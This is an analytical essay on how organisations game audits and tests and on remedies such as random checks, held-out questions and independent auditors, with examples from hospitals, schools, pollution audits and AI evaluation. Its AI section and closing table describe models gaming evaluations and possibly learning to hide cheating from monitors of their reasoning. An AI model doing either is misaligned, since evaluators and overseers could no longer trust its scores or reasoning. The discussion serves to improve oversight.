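|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 10 checks | 90% | 35% | 2.6 |
| No failures in 22 checks | 80% | 10% | 8.1 |
| At most two failures in 50 checks | 99% | 11% | 8.8 |

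A pass is about as informative under the second rule as under the third, but the second rule fails a fifth of the sound hospitals. The extra checks mainly make sound hospitals less likely to fail by chance.

Random checks are much better at finding widespread neglect than rare faults. If a hospital fails only 1 per cent of the requirements, the auditor needs about 230 checks for a 90 per cent chance of finding a failure. If the auditor draws 22 requirements from a list of 100, a vital one such as a working oxygen supply has only a 22 per cent chance of being checked. Navaie argues that safety claims need stronger evidence when the possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse. On a checklist, this would mean always checking the few requirements whose failure could kill someone and drawing the rest at random. Hospitals would know about the fixed checks, but they ought to prepare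 for those anyway.

The auditor also has to draw from all 100 requirements each time. If the 20 checked each year are excluded from later draws, a hospital knows exactly which 20 are left in the fifth year. The English rule that cleaning auditors alternate between the halves of a ward has the same weakness.

Drawing checks at random is not enough if an organisation can move its work to where auditors make fewer checks. In Chile, an auction exposed a purchasing officer to 51 checks and a direct contract to 19, and officers moved away from auctions. If auditors drew 15 checks for every purchase, they could expect to find one or two infractions in a purchase of either kind, and officers would gain little by switching. However, auditors would examine each auction less thoroughly.

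ISA 240, the international standard on how financial auditors should deal with the risk of fraud, already requires them to include an element of unpredictability when they decide which procedures to carry out, when and how extensively. They may test an account they would normally skip because it is small, visit a branch without notice or change how they pick their samples.

Suppose an auditor always examines invoices above £10,000, and a dishonest manager keeps false ones just below that amount. If 5 per cent of the smaller invoices are false, an unexpected sample of 20 of the smaller invoices will include at least one false invoice about 64 per cent of the time. Such a sample changes only the auditor's procedure, and the accounting rules remain public. But the standard lets auditors judge how much unpredictability to include, so an auditor who is short of time could comply by adding a token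 unexpected check.

### When the list leaves out what matters

A random draw from the published list shows only how well an organisation meets that list. Suppose the list covers 60 per cent of what matters to patients, and a hospital neglects 10 per cent of the listed work and 40 per cent of the unlisted work. The hospital then neglects 22 per cent of what matters. An auditor who checked every listed requirement would still report 10 per cent, because extra checks only make the estimate for the list more precise.

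The omission can be large even when a list looks complete. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, point out that an examiner can test most school standards in many ways. For example, a standard might say that pupils should understand graphs of straight lines, but the test writer might always draw lines that slope upwards and cross the vertical axis above zero. A teacher could then safely skip every other kind of line. A test could include every standard and still leave out most of what pupils should know.

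A regulator therefore has to decide what it wants to learn before it can judge whether the list is adequate. Koretz and Béguin criticise an American panel that considered how to use the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a low-stakes national test, to check the states' own results. The panel decided that any growth on the national test should count as confirming growth on a state test, because factors such as format and difficulty could make the two trends differ. Koretz and Béguin reply that format is rarely part of what a state wants pupils to learn, so there is reason to doubt a gain that disappears when the format changes.

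One way to leave less out of the criteria is to write broader requirements, such as the Joint Commission's single sentence about keeping essential equipment in safe condition. Auditors then have to use more judgment, and two of them may reach different conclusions. Another way is to keep the list and add a held-out check.

### Unfamiliar questions inside a familiar test

Koretz and Béguin see several problems with checking school scores against a second, low-stakes test. The national assessment covers only three grades and does not run every year. Pupils may also try less hard on it, and schools may leave different pupils out of each test. They propose putting the held-out check inside the high-stakes test instead.

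They would add questions on material that pupils ought to know but the test normally skips, and questions on familiar material in an unfamiliar style. A guide to one Massachusetts test, for example, told pupils to rely on the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 for questions on Pythagoras' theorem, because the answers would generally be whole numbers. An unfamiliar question might ask for the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 4 and 5, which is √41. A pupil who understands the theorem can answer it, but one who has only memorised the ratios can't.

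The unfamiliar questions may be harder from the start, so testers need a baseline. Suppose pupils correctly answer 60 per cent of the usual questions and 55 per cent of the unfamiliar ones in the first year, and 72 and 58 per cent in the third. They gained 12 points on the usual questions but only 3 on the unfamiliar ones, so about 9 points may be inflation. Testers who added the unfamiliar questions only in the third year would see a gap of 14 points without knowing how much of it was there in the first year.

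Including them from the first year solves this but creates other problems. Nobody knows yet which predictable features of the test teachers will exploit, so the designers have to guess what to guard against. Teachers may also have seen the questions by the second year. Koretz and Béguin describe five arrangements that handle these problems differently.

| When the unfamiliar questions enter | Advantage | Drawback |
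|---|---|---|
| First year, and the same ones every year | Clear baseline | Designers must guess what teachers will coach, and teachers may learn the questions |
| First year, in several sets that take turns | Clear baseline, with less risk that teachers learn the questions | Designers still have to guess, and need more questions |
| After the test has run for some years | Designers can target coaching they have seen | No baseline |
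| Some in the first year and more later | Baseline and better targeting | Takes up more of the test |
| Later, with pupils elsewhere also taking them to provide a baseline | Baseline and better targeting | Expensive, and those pupils may differ or not try |

Even without a baseline, testers can compare schools with each other. If students score 20 points lower on unfamiliar questions than on usual ones at schools whose scores have risen fast, and 8 points lower elsewhere, coaching is a likely reason. Koretz and Barron made a similar comparison in Kentucky in 1998, although they had only the test's ordinary new questions. In three of four comparisons in mathematics, new questions were somewhat harder, relative to reused ones, at schools with larger gains. They found no such pattern in reading. The new questions resembled the old ones, so coaching may have helped with both, and the comparison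 probably understated the effect of coaching.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports the first three trials of the proposal, on mathematics tests where earlier research had found inflation. The unfamiliar questions worked as expected in many cases. The gap was related to factors that earlier research had linked to test preparation, such as a school's poverty and whether a pupil had just missed the "proficient" mark the year before. But several comparisons found nothing despite the known inflation, so a small gap on such questions is weak evidence that scores are sound.

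Koretz and Béguin consider it impractical to make the whole test unpredictable, partly because test writers would have to produce far more material. Scores from different years would also be harder to compare, since testers normally reuse some questions to put two years on the same scale. But if teachers coach pupils on the reused questions, gains from coaching are counted as learning.

Adding unfamiliar questions is also politically difficult, because teachers and officials all want scores to rise, and such questions can only reduce the gains or leave them unchanged, at least for the first few years. Koretz and Béguin conclude that either the policy would have to change or someone with no stake in the gains would have to be involved.

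A trial run before the stakes are attached cannot replace these later checks. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook on testing, endorses Koretz and Hamilton's argument that evidence from low-stakes conditions is not enough to justify using a test for accountability. The same should apply when a regulator tries out a checklist on volunteer hospitals. The checklist may separate good hospitals from bad ones in the pilot but stop doing so once a licence depends on the result.

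### Private tests for AI models

For AI models, a held-out check is usually a set of questions the developer has not seen. A developer can keep such a set from the staff who train its models, but outsiders have to trust that it has done so. A university group or non-profit evaluator has less interest in a high score, though it may depend on the developer for access or money. A government body such as AISI can build its own test.

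Private questions can leak without anyone stealing them. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy. Question writers may use similar questions elsewhere. Evaluators also like to publish a few examples, and a developer can learn the style of the rest from them. A developer who can test one version after another can learn something about the questions from the scores alone. Evaluators can limit the damage by allowing few attempts, replacing questions after use, and getting developers to agree not to store the questions.

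Training can also spoil a check by rewarding a model for passing it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can read this text for signs that a model is looking for a loophole. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it hides this reasoning from its training graders, the programs or models that score the work. If graders penalised any reasoning that mentioned cheating, a model might learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI gives up a way of correcting bad reasoning directly, but evaluators keep a warning sign that training has not deliberately removed.

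This protection is incomplete because training on the final answers may still change the reasoning that leads to them, and outsiders can't easily confirm that a company follows the practice.

### Outcomes that people record for other reasons

A regulator may not need a secret test if someone already keeps suitable records for another purpose, such as the satellite readings of American air pollution or the nursing homes' payrolls. Organisations have less reason to distort such records, and doing so may cause them other problems.

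But records of outcomes are often slow and noisy. Suppose two similar hospitals each carry out 1,000 operations a year, and the risk of death is 1.5 per cent at one and 1 per cent at the other. They would expect 15 and 10 deaths a year, but either number commonly varies by three or four through luck alone. A regulator would need several years of data, adjusted for how ill the patients were, to be confident of a difference. It could still use a worrying figure sooner to decide where to send an inspector.

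If a regulator rewards hospitals for low death rates, the hospitals have a reason to turn away the sickest patients. Outcome data such as death rates therefore work better as a check on the whole audit system than as another audit criterion.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Better checks help little if the auditor has a reason to hide what they find. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true level was typically higher.

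The researchers spent two years testing a different system. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the trial involved 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 entered the new system. The others kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same spots in the plant. In the second year, auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy.

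UChicago Urban Labs' summary, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reports that auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent, less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit. These figures imply that false reports of compliance fell from about 29 per cent of readings to about 6 per cent. Auditors also reported pollution levels 50 to 70 per cent higher than under the old system.

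Suppose that 40 of every 100 readings are truly within the limit and that auditors report all 40 correctly. Under the old system, 69 readings would appear compliant, and 58 per cent of those would truly be within the limit. Under the new system, 46 would appear compliant, and 87 per cent of those would be within the limit.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had been the most likely to face penalties.

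The legal limits were public and the same for both groups, so an audit can become much more informative without any change to its criteria. But the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered most. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditor's reason to please the plant, while the repeat readings and the bonus gave the auditor a reason to be accurate. A plant could still run more cleanly on the day the auditor came.

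Repeat readings, or back-checks, follow the same arithmetic as random checks. If an auditor falsifies 30 per cent of readings, ten back-checks have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one false reading. Pollution varies from week to week, so one mismatch is weak evidence of falsification. A long series of readings just under the limit that nobody else can reproduce is much stronger evidence.

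Schools can use back-checks too. After developing a method for detecting teachers who cheated on tests, researchers helped Chicago's school administrators retest pupils in 2002. Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* reports that the retest results strongly supported the method.

Brundage and colleagues want similar safeguards for audits of frontier AI developers. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the developers, and people moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Random assignment is not yet realistic because AI has too few qualified auditors.

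### How much inspectors should decide

A regulator that draws requirements at random may not want to choose organisations the same way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that choosing organisations at random can waste inspections. They worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at one group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance at these plants improved only slightly.

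According to the researchers, this happened because the extra visits were poorly targeted. Duflo and colleagues found that when inspectors could choose which plants to visit, half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Simulations based on the experiment suggest that visits targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014), they estimated that an average visit in the group with extra inspections imposed only about half as much cost on plants, because random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters.

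The regulator's information about plants was still poor, so inspectors could easily be wrong. They were also free only to choose which plants to visit, and the study gives no support for letting them change the criteria or the pass mark. For a fixed checklist, it suggests applying the same criteria everywhere but sending auditors more often to organisations with complaints or bad records.

But targeted visits give a misleading picture of the whole group. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator makes 20 visits. Random visits would reach two of the ten on average, while well-targeted ones might reach eight. Anyone who treated the targeted visits as typical would conclude that 40 per cent of all plants were extreme polluters. A regulator can avoid this by choosing some of the plants it visits at random, which also gives it a chance of finding a bad plant that nobody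 suspected.

### What the remedies cost

Organisations get almost as much fair warning when the list of what may be checked is public and only the selection from it is secret. Held-out questions give them less warning, and a school may reasonably object to a penalty for failing on something it was not told about. Koretz and Béguin treat a gap between scores on usual and unfamiliar questions as a sign of possible score inflation. A regulator could likewise treat such a gap as a reason to open an inquiry before it changes anyone's grade.

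Auditors will also agree less often. If a hospital fails 10 per cent of the requirements, and one failed check means failing the audit, two auditors who each make ten random checks will reach different verdicts about 45 per cent of the time. With 22 checks each, they will disagree about 18 per cent of the time. Auditors who choose their own procedures will disagree because of differences in judgement as well as chance. A hospital that fails can complain, sometimes correctly, that an equally good hospital had an easier audit.

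Feedback suffers mainly when the questions themselves are secret. An auditor who draws from a public list can explain every failure afterwards, because the next audit draws a new sample. But if testers keep the questions secret and tell a teacher only that pupils did badly on the unfamiliar ones, the teacher doesn't know what to teach differently. If they show the teacher the questions, they have to write new ones.

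A secret also becomes harder to keep as more people need to know it. If 30 people have access to a private test and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 45 per cent. KPMG got its inspection lists through insiders with this kind of access. An auditor can reduce the risk by drawing the sample on the morning of the visit, but that does not work for a test that takes months to write.

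Appeals are hardest to decide when the evidence is secret, because an organisation can't easily dispute a question it isn't allowed to read, even though it may often have good grounds to do so. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because it could read them. If a private test had as many faults, good models would fail it, and their developers might have no way to show that the test was at fault.

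Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. One way would be to let an independent reviewer read a disputed question in confidence. Evaluators could also publish questions they no longer use so that outsiders can look for faults, but by then someone may already have lost a licence or a sale because of the result.

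The table matches each form of gaming to the remedy that addresses it most directly.

| Form of gaming | Remedy | Main limit or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing only the checks that usually come up | Fresh random draw from the full public list | Misses rare faults and unlisted work |
| Neglecting work outside the criteria (narrowing) | Broader criteria, and held-out checks on unlisted work | Less fair warning and more disagreement between auditors |
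| Meeting the criteria only during the visit (staging) | Unannounced visits, and outcome data from other days | Staff may react once the auditor arrives, and outcome data are noisy |
| Moving work to where auditors check less | Equal checks for every procedure | Less thorough checks of complex work |
| Coaching pupils or training models on familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions and private tests | Leaks, weaker feedback and the need for new questions |
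| Picking favourable definitions or data | Measures that the auditor chooses, and records kept for another purpose | Available records may not match the quality in question |
| Falsifying records | Independent back-checks on a random sample | Cost of repeating the work |
| Obtaining the sample in advance | Drawing it at the last moment | Auditors have less time to prepare |
| Choosing or pressuring a lenient auditor | Random assignment and central payment | Needs enough qualified auditors |
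| A model learning to hide misconduct in its written reasoning | Keeping the reasoning out of what training graders see | Training may still affect it indirectly, and outsiders can't easily confirm the practice |
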